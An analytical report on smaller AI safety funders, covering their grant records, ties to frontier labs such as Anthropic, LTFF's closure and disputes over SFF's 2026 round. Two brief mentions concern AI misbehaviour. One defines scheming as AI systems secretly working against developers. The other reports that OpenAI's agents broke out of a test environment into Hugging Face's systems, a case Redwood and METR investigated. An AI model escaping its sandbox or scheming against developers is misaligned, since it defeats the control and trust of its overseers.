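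Several regrantors based their decisions partly on what other funders were doing. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000 partly because it has "a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects". Thomas Larsen gave it $10,000 and made the same point. Nanda was happy to give $60,000 to a blogging fellowship that the existing funders had missed. Marius Hobbhahn's largest grant, $25,000 to Lightcone, did not reflect his priorities, since he had meant to use his budget for individuals studying scheming (AI systems that secretly work against their developers).

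### Funders that publish less

Schmidt Sciences publishes enough detail to classify its work but not to calculate its total funding. Its 2025 program put more than $10m into 27 academic research projects on AI safety, making its portfolio the most clearly technical among the smaller funders. It has since listed another 21 projects without saying how much they received in total, and by the start of November it had announced no awards from its three 2026 calls.

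Macroscopic gave around $30m in 2025, in grants that range from $100,000 to $15m. The EA Forum names four past grantees: the Institute for Law and AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and a New York University program on the minds and ethics of nonhumans. These match Macroscopic's stated interests in AI welfare, conflict between AI systems and governance. But the list doesn't include amounts, and a single $15m grant would be half the annual total, so the list shows little about Macroscopic's priorities.

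Astralis's three named grantees also fit its strategy. Two of them, the Institute for Law & AI's EU team and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, do policy work, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub builds the field in Asia. Astralis raised and spent more than $30m on over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, or about $2m each. Most of those grantees are not among its public examples.

GTR names four organizations that it has supported since 2023: the KIRA Center, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Safe AI Germany and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Their work covers technical research, policy and field-building. GTR says it prioritizes people, but the list includes no individuals, perhaps because organizations are easier to name.

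### What grant size can tell you

Average grant size is a second source of evidence, especially about whether funders prefer people or organizations. The averages differ by a factor of about 300.

| Funder and period | Grants | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot rapid grants, to November 2026 | 1,181 | $3.50m | $3,000 |
| Manifund regrants, spring 2025 to June 2026 | 146 | $2.0m | $14,000 |
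| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16m | $37,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2025 | 20 | $1.16m | $58,000 |
| BlueDot career transition grants, to November 2026 | 95 | $5.65m | $59,000 |
| AISTOF grants through Manifund, 2025 | 17 | $1.75m | $103,000 |
| Founders Pledge, first half of 2026 | 5 | $1.16m | $233,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | 27 | $10m | $370,000 |
| SFF, 2025 | 88 | $34.33m | $390,000 |
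| FLI's listed grants, 2025 | 8 | $7.08m | $885,000 |

BlueDot's two programs together made 1,276 grants for $9.15m, an average of about $7,200. Few of the grants are close to that average, because the rapid grants are mostly much smaller and the career grants much larger. Career grants are 7% of the grants but 62% of the money. SFF's average is also misleading, because a few large grants pull it up. Its median grant is about $240,000.

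Nobody can run an organization for long on $3,000, so BlueDot's rapid grants must mostly support individuals, events and small projects. A $2m grant almost certainly goes to an organization. Between those amounts, size is a poor guide to the kind of recipient. SFF gave an average of $230,000 to three research programs led by David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth, about the same as its median grant. A $230,000 grant to a policy group could cover one or two of its staff for a year.

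The way funders count grants also affects what they appear to fund. Manifund records the $365,000 for Forethought as five grants averaging $73,000, because five regrantors contributed. A foundation that gave the same amount as a single grant would look like a funder of organizations.

Small grants can also come from a division of labor. When Manifund explained its regranting program, it said that Open Philanthropy and SFF, which are slower but have much more money, were better suited to funding organizations' yearly budgets. *We're building grantmaking.ai* makes a similar argument for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range it says big funders can't serve. The first round of grantmaking.ai distributed $1m to 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of $30,303. Its founders had largely set that average before anyone applied, and they could still believe that most of the field's money should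 go to large organizations.

Some small grants are also the first stage of large ones. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a technical research group that started with $143,000 from four people in August 2023. SFF recommended $276,000 for it two years later. Timaeus eventually merged with Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example because it went well, so it doesn't show how often small grants lead to larger ones. It does show that a funder's grants can be small because its grantees are new, whatever the funder thinks about funding people versus organizations.

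### The fund that closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35m, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. Many went to individuals. The fund paid out $12.16m in the 16 months to April 2023 and accepted 37% of all applications (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). According to Manifund, it was still giving $5–6m a year through 2024, but only $1.2m in 2025.

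The managers closed LTFF because of limits on what it could fund, not because they had lost faith in small grants, as these totals alone might suggest. LTFF was part of EA Funds, which belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that has to protect its legal position and reputation. The manager who announced the closure, speaking personally, wrote that most of the fund's grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but that a meaningful share of the grants they were most excited about did not. These included grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy or nonpartisan advocacy.

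Such grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal or reputational risk. Over time, the manager began to limit what they considered to what CEA could easily handle. This is very difficult to see in a grant record, because a project that nobody considers is never rejected. For example, LTFF's managers might have wanted to make more policy grants in a year when they made few.

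The friction was only one reason for closing. The managers worked part-time and thought they had more useful things to do, such as running Lightcone Commons. Also, few others were making AI safety grants in 2017, but several funders now run large programs for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building. The announcement doesn't specify how much each cause contributed to the fall in grants.

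The managers closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. They had about $3.7m left. Around $0.9m went to the new Transformative AI Fund, and most of the remaining $2.8m went to existing applicants through Lightcone Commons, which can pay individuals, companies, political nonprofits and groups outside the United States. Lightcone Commons let the managers make the kinds of grants that were awkward at CEA, and their decision to move most of the money there is fairly good evidence that they still believed in those grants.

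The Transformative AI Fund remains at CEA, which is working to reduce the friction. The fund had published no grants by 1 November. Once it does, they can be compared with the grants that former LTFF managers support through Lightcone Commons. If the new fund makes far fewer grants to companies and policy projects, CEA's constraints would be one likely reason, though its new head may also have different tastes.

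### What the records leave out

The smaller funders gave around $184m in 2025 if FLI's unlisted grants all went to AI safety. The lists from SFF, FLI, Manifund and LTFF itemize about $49m of this. SFF accounts for about 70% of that $49m, so most general claims about what smaller funders support largely describe SFF.

The biggest gap in the grant records is at Longview, which directed over $60m to AI safety in 2025, almost twice as much as SFF, but reports on its private funds only to donors. Its Frontier AI Fund says it supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but doesn't give a full breakdown. If Longview spent most of its money on technical research, the smaller funders as a whole could lean towards technical work despite SFF's preference for policy.

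AISTOF's grants are nearly as hard to trace. It says it has made more than 150 since September 2023, but its Manifund account shows only 17 grants in 2025. These total $1.75m, about an eighth of its estimated giving that year. AISTOF also contributes to the Alignment Project's pool for technical research. UK AISI puts the pool at £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, but doesn't say how much AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences or Halcyon Futures contributed, so some of these funders may be putting considerably more into technical research than their own grant lists show.

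Other gaps probably cause public records to understate sensitive political work more than academic research, although the Alignment Project is an exception. A group that lobbies officials or exposes a company has more reason to keep its donors private than a university laboratory does. Longview says it uses its private funds partly for confidential projects. At LTFF, 52 of the 327 grantees in the 2022–23 report asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly, and those grants made up 12% of the money. Universities, by contrast, like to announce their awards. The dates of Schmidt's second group of grants are known only because two universities publicized theirs.

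Trace, Manifund's database, fills some of the gaps with estimates, which are marked as such. *Announcing Trace* argues that "guesses are more helpful than nothing". Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. For AISTOF, Trace itemizes only 9% of an estimated $47m, so it can't show how the money was divided among types of work. Trace's coverage grew from $2.8bn at launch in August 2026 to $3.5bn by November. The increase is too large to be only new giving and must include older grants that Manifund had missed at launch.

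The final table compares what funders say with what they have recorded. The percentages come from the ranges above.

| Funder | Stated priority | Recorded spending | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tallinn and SFF | Legal limits on AI, safety specifications and hardware controls | 39–62% policy and 13–28% technical in 2025 | Well in 2025; the largest 2026 grants are more technical |
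| FLI | Public campaigning | 24–96% of listed grants for policy, plus $5.8m on its own marketing | Well for its own programs; unclear for $19.6m of grants |
| Founders Pledge | Tests that regulators can use | 66% technical, 9–34% policy | Closely |
| Schmidt Sciences | Academic technical research | $10m for 27 technical projects | Closely |
| BlueDot | New people and projects | 62% of grant money for career changes | Closely |
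| LTFF and the Transformative AI Fund | Small, early grants | LTFF's 2025 grants averaged $58,000; none published by its successor | Well on size; host constraints affected LTFF's choices |
| Manifund | Leaves priorities to regrantors | 25–39% technical and 7–43% policy among the top twenty projects | No single priority to compare |
| Macroscopic | Misuse, cooperation and AI welfare | About $30m; four grantees named without amounts | The names fit; the balance is unknown |
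| Astralis | Policy and safety capacity in Europe and Asia | Over $30m in 18 months; three grantees named | The names fit; the balance is unknown |
| GTR | People over set projects | Four organizations named without amounts | Unclear |
| Longview | Both technical work and policy, with US advocacy underfunded | Over $60m, mostly reported in private | Unclear |
| AISTOF | Urgent gaps | $1.75m itemized of about $15m | Unclear |

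## Financial ties to frontier labs, and grants that scrutinize them

Two funders can pay for the same safety test, one to help frontier labs and the other to expose their failings. A funder's shared programs, shareholdings, and rules about whose money it accepts are better clues to how it sees the labs.

### Funding research together with the labs

The largest shared program is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures backed it from its launch in July 2025, alongside Anthropic. AISTOF joined in February 2026 with OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the £27m total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division also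 supply computing power.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first grants. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applicant teams and funded 60. It judged every application partly on "actionability" and helped the shortlisted teams sharpen their theories of change. One funded team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and hopes policymakers and AI developers will use the results.

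Such programs are based on the belief that safety methods must reach the people who build the models, because only they can change how a model is trained. Some grantees say this openly. FAR.AI, for example, wants to influence which safety standards the labs adopt by 2028, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Suppose again that a method has a 60% chance of working and a 20% chance of adoption, so the chance of both is 12%. If working with the labs doubles the chance of adoption to 40%, the funder can let them steer it towards somewhat less promising research, and the chance of both will still exceed 12% as long as the method's chance of working stays above 30%. But this reasoning applies only to methods that a lab might want. An investigation into a lab's conduct doesn't depend on the lab adopting it, and most labs would prefer that nobody funded one.

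The labs have some influence over the Alignment Project, though probably not control. The institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it doesn't mention the labs having a vote. But one of the project's advisers, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board.

Google DeepMind helped fund Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for research on interacting AI agents and helped shape its questions. Schmidt manages the call, but one of the three papers that inspired it came from Google DeepMind, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and invites academic and independent researchers to apply.

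Companies have unusually good reasons to cooperate on this problem. The failures happen between different companies' agents, so no company can see all of them, and every company loses if customers stop trusting agents. Schmidt's participation is therefore weak evidence of whether it would fund research that embarrassed a partner.

Control of a shared program can also change after donors join. Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which started in October 2023 with more than $10m. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body. At first an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the companies' association now manages money that philanthropists gave for independent research. Manifund reports that the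 fund has named no new grantees since December 2025 and seems to be winding down.

AISTOF's participation in the Alignment Project may not be separate evidence that funders have confidence in working with labs, because AISTOF's founder, JueYan Zhang, also advises Schmidt's AI safety program. The two funders may still have made their decisions independently.

### Paying people to watch the labs

SFF recommended $371,000 in 2025 for AI Lab Watch, which assesses the labs' safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. The Main Track supplied about three quarters of this combined funding and the Freedom Track the rest. Together the two grants made up 1.8% of the round. The recommenders may have valued this work more than that small share suggests, because a watchdog needs only a few careful readers and no large computers.

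OAISIS has since renamed itself the AI Whistleblower Initiative, and under that name it is one of the four grantees that GTR identifies. The two funders' support for whistleblowers is therefore support for a single organization, and the chain they are paying for runs roughly like this:

grant → confidential advice for a worried employee → a disclosure → a regulator, journalist or court that acts on it

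None of these steps needs the lab's permission. They can work only if people inside the labs know about dangers their employers would rather not publish, and if some of them will risk saying so. The second condition is less certain, since an employee who speaks may lose a career and valuable shares. A funder can back whistleblowers without being hostile to the labs, though. GTR also supports Apollo Research, whose tests of AI models are easier to run with the developers' cooperation.

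Other investigators enter a lab by invitation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

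Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood that grant the previous November, and SFF is among METR's funders. Because philanthropists fund their organizations, the investigators could criticize OpenAI without risking their main income, although they still needed OpenAI to give them access. The Redwood grant was almost 60 times as large as SFF's two watchdog grants combined, but it also covers technical research unrelated to investigating companies.

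Some donors have a financial interest in more scrutiny of the labs, the opposite of a shareholder's interest. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, campaigns for independent safety audits of the labs. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. Brundage says in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that the insurer values audits for checking compliance with the standards it writes. This interest could lead the insurer to favor audits of risks that insurers cover over audits of risks too large for anyone to insure.

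SFF's inspection prize is meant to get the labs to do some of the monitoring themselves. Tallinn will contribute at least $5m, and will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5m. If others contribute $10m, the prize will reach its maximum of $20m. It has no deadline, and SFF will also consider grants to help prepare an inspection.

Rivals make good inspectors in some ways. They know where a frontier lab is likely to cut corners, and they gain if a competitor has to fix a problem before its next release. For the same reasons, a lab may fear losing trade secrets to them and refuse to let them in. Two labs that expect to inspect each other repeatedly also have a reason to be lenient, which is presumably why SFF wants independent supervision. Even $20m is little money for a frontier lab, so the prize is more likely to help a lab that already wants inspections than to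 persuade one that doesn't.

### Rules on lab money

On paper, the Astralis Foundation is the most financially independent of the labs. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, nor from governments or from political parties active in AI policy. This probably helps a funder that wants to talk to several governments and is considering paying for oversight of the companies. It could also lose Astralis a lot of donations, because the foundation is trying to direct $100m a year just as thousands of lab employees are becoming rich.

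As Manifund describes it, the rule doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies. An engineer with a few thousand Anthropic shares can't donate to Astralis, but a venture capitalist with a much larger holding apparently can. The rule keeps out people whose employer could pressure them, but it may still allow donors who would lose money if AI share prices fell.

Coefficient Giving wants to invest in AI companies itself. On 22 October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), so that Coefficient doesn't profit from companies that its AI policy grants might affect. According to AMF, Coefficient plans to make several hundred million dollars of these investments by the end of 2027, but nobody knows yet what the shares will be worth.

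The arrangement removes most of the conflict, but perhaps not all of it. AMF is already one of Coefficient's largest grantees. In August Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212m grant for AMF's bed nets, funded by Good Ventures. If, to use invented figures, AMF later receives shares worth $300m and Good Ventures then gives it $100m less in cash than it otherwise would have, Good Ventures has gained $100m from the companies' success. Coefficient may well ignore the shares when it decides what to give AMF, but choosing a charity it had never planned to fund would have made the separation cleaner.

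### Who bought Anthropic shares

Several of the people and organizations behind AI safety grants helped finance Anthropic at the start. Anthropic raised $124m in 2021 in its first large funding round, the Series A, and named the Center for Emerging Risk Research, as Macroscopic was then called, among the investors. The table shows the investors Anthropic named in that round and the next.

| Investor | Series A, 2021 | Series B, 2022 | Where the investor's AI safety money goes now |
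| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the round | Took part | SFF and Lightcone Commons |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Took part | Took part | Macroscopic's own grants |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Took part | Not named | Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons |
| Eric Schmidt | Took part | Not named | Schmidt Sciences |

SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences expect to give up to $184m in 2026. Together with the $15m that Tallinn and Moskovitz offered Lightcone Commons, this money from early Anthropic investors makes up about a third of what the smaller funders expect to distribute. That estimate is probably a little too high, since Macroscopic's $100m is a ceiling and also covers animal welfare. It also doesn't show which investors still own Anthropic shares. Coefficient's new policy covers investments that it and Good Ventures make, which are separate from shares that Moskovitz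 bought personally.

Macroscopic is the clearest case of a grantmaker that invested in a lab directly. Its EA Forum page lists both Anthropic rounds under "past investments", which could mean that it has sold the shares or only that it bought them some time ago. *Polaris Ventures*, an EA Forum page about the same organization under an earlier name, put its assets at around $200m in July 2022. Giving away up to $100m this year would use as much as half of that, so its assets have probably grown a good deal since. Anthropic shares could easily explain the growth, but so could other investments or new donations.

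At least one of Macroscopic's grantees takes a position that the labs might not welcome. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines proposals for states to license private organizations that would compete to certify AI developers. The institute objects to letting developers choose who oversees them. Macroscopic may not have paid for this work, but it supported the institute despite having invested in Anthropic.

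### Tallinn as investor and critic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and he now pays for campaigns to restrict or even halt what Anthropic does. Critics ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it. They add that investing in a company can look like endorsing it, and that owning shares makes it harder to criticize the company later.

Tallinn has answered them in public. He says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have done something similar. He thinks Anthropic would probably have turned to venture capitalists without him, because prominent founders have no trouble raising money. The investments increase what he can give away, and they pay best when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will need the money most.

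Displacement is central to this defense. Suppose an investor puts $1m into a lab, and others would have supplied 90% of it anyway. The lab gains only $100,000. If the shares rise twentyfold in five years and the investor gives away half the proceeds, safety groups receive $10m. That is $9m more than they would have received if the investor had donated the original $1m, and the extra $9m is 90 times what the lab gained. With these invented figures, the investment is a mistake only if an extra dollar does more than 90 times as much harm at the lab as it does good at a safety group.

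The delay makes the result less impressive. If safety work loses value at a yearly rate of 0.3, because later work has less time to matter, $10m donated after five years is worth about $2.2m today. At a rate of 1.0 it is worth about $67,000, far less than the original $1m. Tallinn has said that the difficulty of selling shares in a private company is a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy doesn't work well if transformative AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's listing should help, once early shareholders are free to sell.

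The calculation also leaves out what an investor provides besides money. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signaling approval and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favor. Tallinn says the signal worried him too, and that he discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI before investing. He thinks having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but he isn't sure. It still isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

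He also accepts that the criticism is fair if people are choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position, rather than a single act. Any one worried investor is easy to replace, but if all of them invest because somebody else would, the lab gets their reputations as well as their money, and nobody with a reason to object is left without a stake in it.

Another criticism is that the limits Tallinn wants to put on AI are too soft. One critic argued that companies could sit through a veto committee's meetings and then get around its decisions, and would rather see money go to local coalitions that block datacenter construction. If Tallinn's shares were affecting his judgment, one would expect him to prefer mild rules.

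SFF's grants don't fit that suspicion very well. MIRI, which wants an international halt, was the third-largest recipient in 2025, and most of its money came through the Freedom Track, which Tallinn favored. He also funded the entire grant to AI Lab Watch, which assesses Anthropic along with its competitors. If he were trying to protect his shares, he could have cut these grants without anyone noticing.

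However, supporting a halt that seems very unlikely to happen puts little of a shareholder's money at risk. A grant to a campaign with a good chance of costing Anthropic money, but not its rivals, would be more revealing, and SFF's 2025 list has no obvious example. The grants make a crude conflict of interest implausible, but they can't rule out a subtler one, in which Tallinn thinks a little better of Anthropic's plans than he would if he had no stake in the company.

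### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic has now listed on the stock market, in a record share offering according to KQED, so many more people will be able to sell shares and give away the proceeds. Nan Ransohoff estimates $37bn to $100bn a year in new giving, based on about $370bn in philanthropic assets held by Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation. The lower figure is based on the owners paying out 10% a year, and the higher one on the companies doubling in value and payouts rising to about 13.5%.

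Most of this won't go to AI safety, but 2% of the lower figure would be $740m a year, more than all the smaller funders together expect to give in 2026. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts it will be one of the two main channels for the new money. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, a remark TNW also reported. He also said that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves.

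Critics worry that the new donors will tilt the field towards the company's view of safety. They mean the belief that researchers can solve alignment soon with enough money and talent, that building advanced models helps them do it, and that technical research reduces risk more than protest or strict laws do. The donors read the same internal documents, share many friends and advisers, and get richer when the company does well. That could be enough to leave groups that call for a halt short of money, even if the donors don't agree on everything or take instructions from anyone.

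Others reply that Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves, and that some criticize the company's safety policies. They point out that employees of drug companies donate to organizations that criticize the drug industry. Governments and older foundations are also funding AI safety, so Anthropic's shareholders won't be the only source of money.

The early investors' record partly supports the replies. Tallinn's money supports groups that want to stop Anthropic's main business, and more of it went to policy work than to technical research in 2025. But Tallinn had decided that AI was dangerous long before he bought the shares, and he has never had to work at the company. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build frontier models is unlikely to take a job building them. The staff may therefore favor technical research because of what they believed when they joined, in which case selling their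 shares wouldn't change their giving much.

The terms of donors' pledges may affect where their money goes as much as their beliefs do. In a comment under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, someone who appears to work at Anthropic described a legally binding pledge of half their shares to 501(c)(3) charities, the most that their employer's matching program covers. US law limits how much those charities can lobby. If the match is one to one, a lobbying group outside the program has to do twice as much good per dollar to be the better choice. A donor who thinks lobbying is the most effective kind of work could therefore reasonably pledge the shares to research charities, and would then appear from the grant record to favor research.

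The amount of new money also depends on the companies' share prices. TNW argues that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that a crash would shrink the budget for watching the labs just when the case for it grew stronger. Tallinn argues almost the reverse, that AI investments pay off when safety work is most needed. Which of them is right depends on the cause of the crash. If investors lose confidence because AI progress has stalled, there is less to fear and the field needs less money, but if a serious accident causes the crash, the field will need money that its donors no longer have.

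AI safety has lost a large donor in this way before. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a few months after its charitable fund began giving large sums to the field. People who had left their jobs to start new projects then had to compete for much less money. Anthropic is a very different company, but its founders' pledges are reportedly not legally binding either.

Other funders could offset a tilt towards technical research by moving their own money to policy as the new donors arrive. Individual donors can do this most easily, because they can pay for lobbying directly. Private foundations can also move money to policy, but they can't pay for lobbying directly. Astralis, which refuses lab employees' money, already funds mostly policy, so it has little technical spending to move.

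## Disputed grants to confrontational and unconventional groups

SFF funded a fair amount of open opposition to AI companies in 2025. It recommended $1.61m for MIRI, $150,000 for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group that filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Together with two grants for monitoring the labs and supporting whistleblowers, these come to $2.9m, about 8% of the round, and MIRI received more than half of that. In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, refused to handle some grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended.

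### Three groups that oppose the labs

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The demand is about as radical as any in the field, but MIRI pursues it by the ordinary methods of books, policy papers and meetings with officials. Most of SFF's 2025 money for MIRI was a matching pledge, and late that year MIRI opened its first public fundraiser in six years, with a $6m target. SFF's 2026 list doesn't include MIRI, so it presumably now relies more on other donors and its own reserves.

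PauseAI US makes a similar demand by different means. It organizes peaceful protests outside AI companies, sets up local volunteer groups and lobbies members of Congress. It has raised money publicly on Manifund, including after an SFF round, and has relied a good deal on individual donors. Michael Dickens, the donor who favors a global ban on superintelligent AI, chose it for his donation in 2024.

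In a forum discussion of an early proposal by Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, one skeptic expected the work mostly to fail, because most advocacy does, but conceded that supporters would probably still consider the grant reasonable a year later. A donor who expects most campaigns to fail learns little when one does, so a disappointing year need not change either side's mind.

The Midas Project pressures individual companies. It tracks changes to their safety policies, publishes documents about their conduct and campaigns when it thinks they have broken a promise. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics, including The Midas Project and Encode, in its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding their opposition, and both groups denied it. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the group.

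The subpoenas also give donors a reason to stay anonymous, since a lab's lawyers may ask who is funding its critics. SFF's 2025 list includes neither PauseAI US nor The Midas Project, but it doesn't show who applied, so their absence isn't evidence that SFF turned them down.

### New limits in SFF's 2026 round

Applications for the main round closed on 22 April 2026. Under the rules in the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, a Speculation Grant again guaranteed an applicant a place.

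By July, SFF had tried to add other rules. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the recommender Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that some of the new eligibility policies were aimed at "avoiding funding a large fraction of 'advocacy' projects". The phrase could mean that SFF wanted to exclude most advocacy applicants, or only to limit their share of the money. Stein-Perlman thought the policies wasted evaluators' time, left several groups of people uncertain and could lead SFF to miss some good grants.

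The recommender who endorsed the post in a comment wanted to write about their main concern, but said SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September. They didn't name the concern, so it may not have been advocacy, though the timing fits. The reply from SFC's staff didn't mention the advocacy policies.

SFC had also asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 of the roughly 200 proposals in the round. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the opinions were never binding. But early messages to recommenders and to Speculators, the people who approve Speculation Grants, had described a body that voted on grants and could veto them. SFC blames internal confusion for the discrepancy, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie,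 takes responsibility for that confusion.

Recommenders would understandably object to a veto. It would come after they had put in weeks of work, and it would take away much of their freedom to fund an applicant their colleagues don't care for.

The unilateralist's curse is also a reasonable argument for some check. If twelve independent recommenders each have a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will back it. A review that catches half of such projects reduces this to 23%. But if the review also stops three in ten good projects that happen to be controversial, the round may lose more than it gains. These numbers are invented, and the recommenders talk to each other, which should prevent some of the mistakes.

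The panel's members aren't disinterested, because SFC invited organizations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before. Four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five are anonymous. In 2025, SFF recommended $2.76m for three of the four named organizations, counting the Center for AI Safety's separate Action Fund.

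They have little financial reason to vote against a rival. FAR.AI's $875,000 is about 1.4% of the 2026 round. If SFC blocked a $500,000 grant and the software spread the money in proportion to existing shares, FAR.AI would gain about $7,000. Reputation is probably a stronger influence. The Foundation for American Innovation needs Republican officials to listen to it, and FAR.AI wants the labs to adopt its methods. Both could lose access if people associated them with a group that had enraged those officials or labs. Their opinions are therefore good evidence of how a grant might hurt moderate organizations, but weaker evidence of whether it would do good overall.

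SFC usually tells recommenders and Speculators how many positive and negative opinions a proposal received, but only its own staff and the funders see who gave each one. This lets a grantee criticize a proposal from a group it may have to work with. It also means that recommenders can't discount an opinion from an organization they know is on bad terms with the applicant.

On 9 September, SFC published an update on what had gone wrong. Manifund quotes Ashkie as writing that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also acknowledged that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended. SFC has a rule against work that inflames public debate, and says it also doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence.

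The rule on violence applies to what a person says, even if the proposed project is harmless. Nearly everyone in the field would accept it, at least in principle. The rule on inflaming debate requires SFC to predict the effects of the work. It is harder to apply, because a campaign can anger a company and its supporters while being accurate and polite, and any campaign that starts to succeed will probably anger someone.

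The refusals are better evidence of SFC's beliefs than of the donors' or the recommenders'. The recommenders wanted the grants, and SFC treats its right to decline them as part of its "basic autonomy", because it takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to arrange. Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder in the same round, but the timing is the only evidence that a second donor made SFC more cautious.

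Eligibility policies and SFC's objections may also explain some of the apparent shift towards technical research in SFF's 2026 grants, so the recommenders could have liked advocacy as much as before.

Refused applicants may still reach the same donors by another route. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund Lightcone Commons, where evaluators, including Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI, can recommend any organization in the world. Lightcone complains on the project's website that funders "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees" because they care more about good publicity than about impact. Lightcone is competing with such funders for donors, but it is at least promising to behave differently. If it does, SFC's refusals will affect where some grants are recorded more than whether they are made.

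### The withdrawn recommendation to John Wentworth

On 30 September, SFF announced the round's recommendations, which included a grant to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on alignment theory. It publicly withdrew the recommendation on 3 October. In a statement quoted by Manifund, SFF said that after the announcement it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money.

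The passages Manifund quotes concern Wentworth's public statements, not the research. SFF had supported that research before, recommending $258,000 in 2025 with contributions from both the Main and Freedom tracks. The round's total fell by about $1.45m in the two weeks after the announcement. That is a rough upper limit on what Wentworth lost, since other revisions may account for part of the drop.

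The funders made this decision themselves, whereas the September refusals came from SFC. If the funders still thought the research was worth funding, they gave it up to avoid supporting someone who had made those statements. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of the funders' own limits than anything else in the round, though it concerns one person and is weak evidence of their views on protest or litigation.

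The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a comparable problem in 2022, over a proposed grant to a foundation connected with the Swedish newspaper *Nya Dagbladet*. FLI says that further checks turned up facts that "blindsided" it, including the newspaper's endorsement of "ethnopluralism", which it considered blatantly inconsistent with its core values. It told the foundation in November that there would be no grant, and later learned of worse material that other people had found. Both funders discovered the problem late, but FLI did so before paying anything. SFF's system makes it harder to catch problems before payment because Speculation Grants are supposed to go out quickly, months before the main recommendations.

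### Unusual projects that attack nobody

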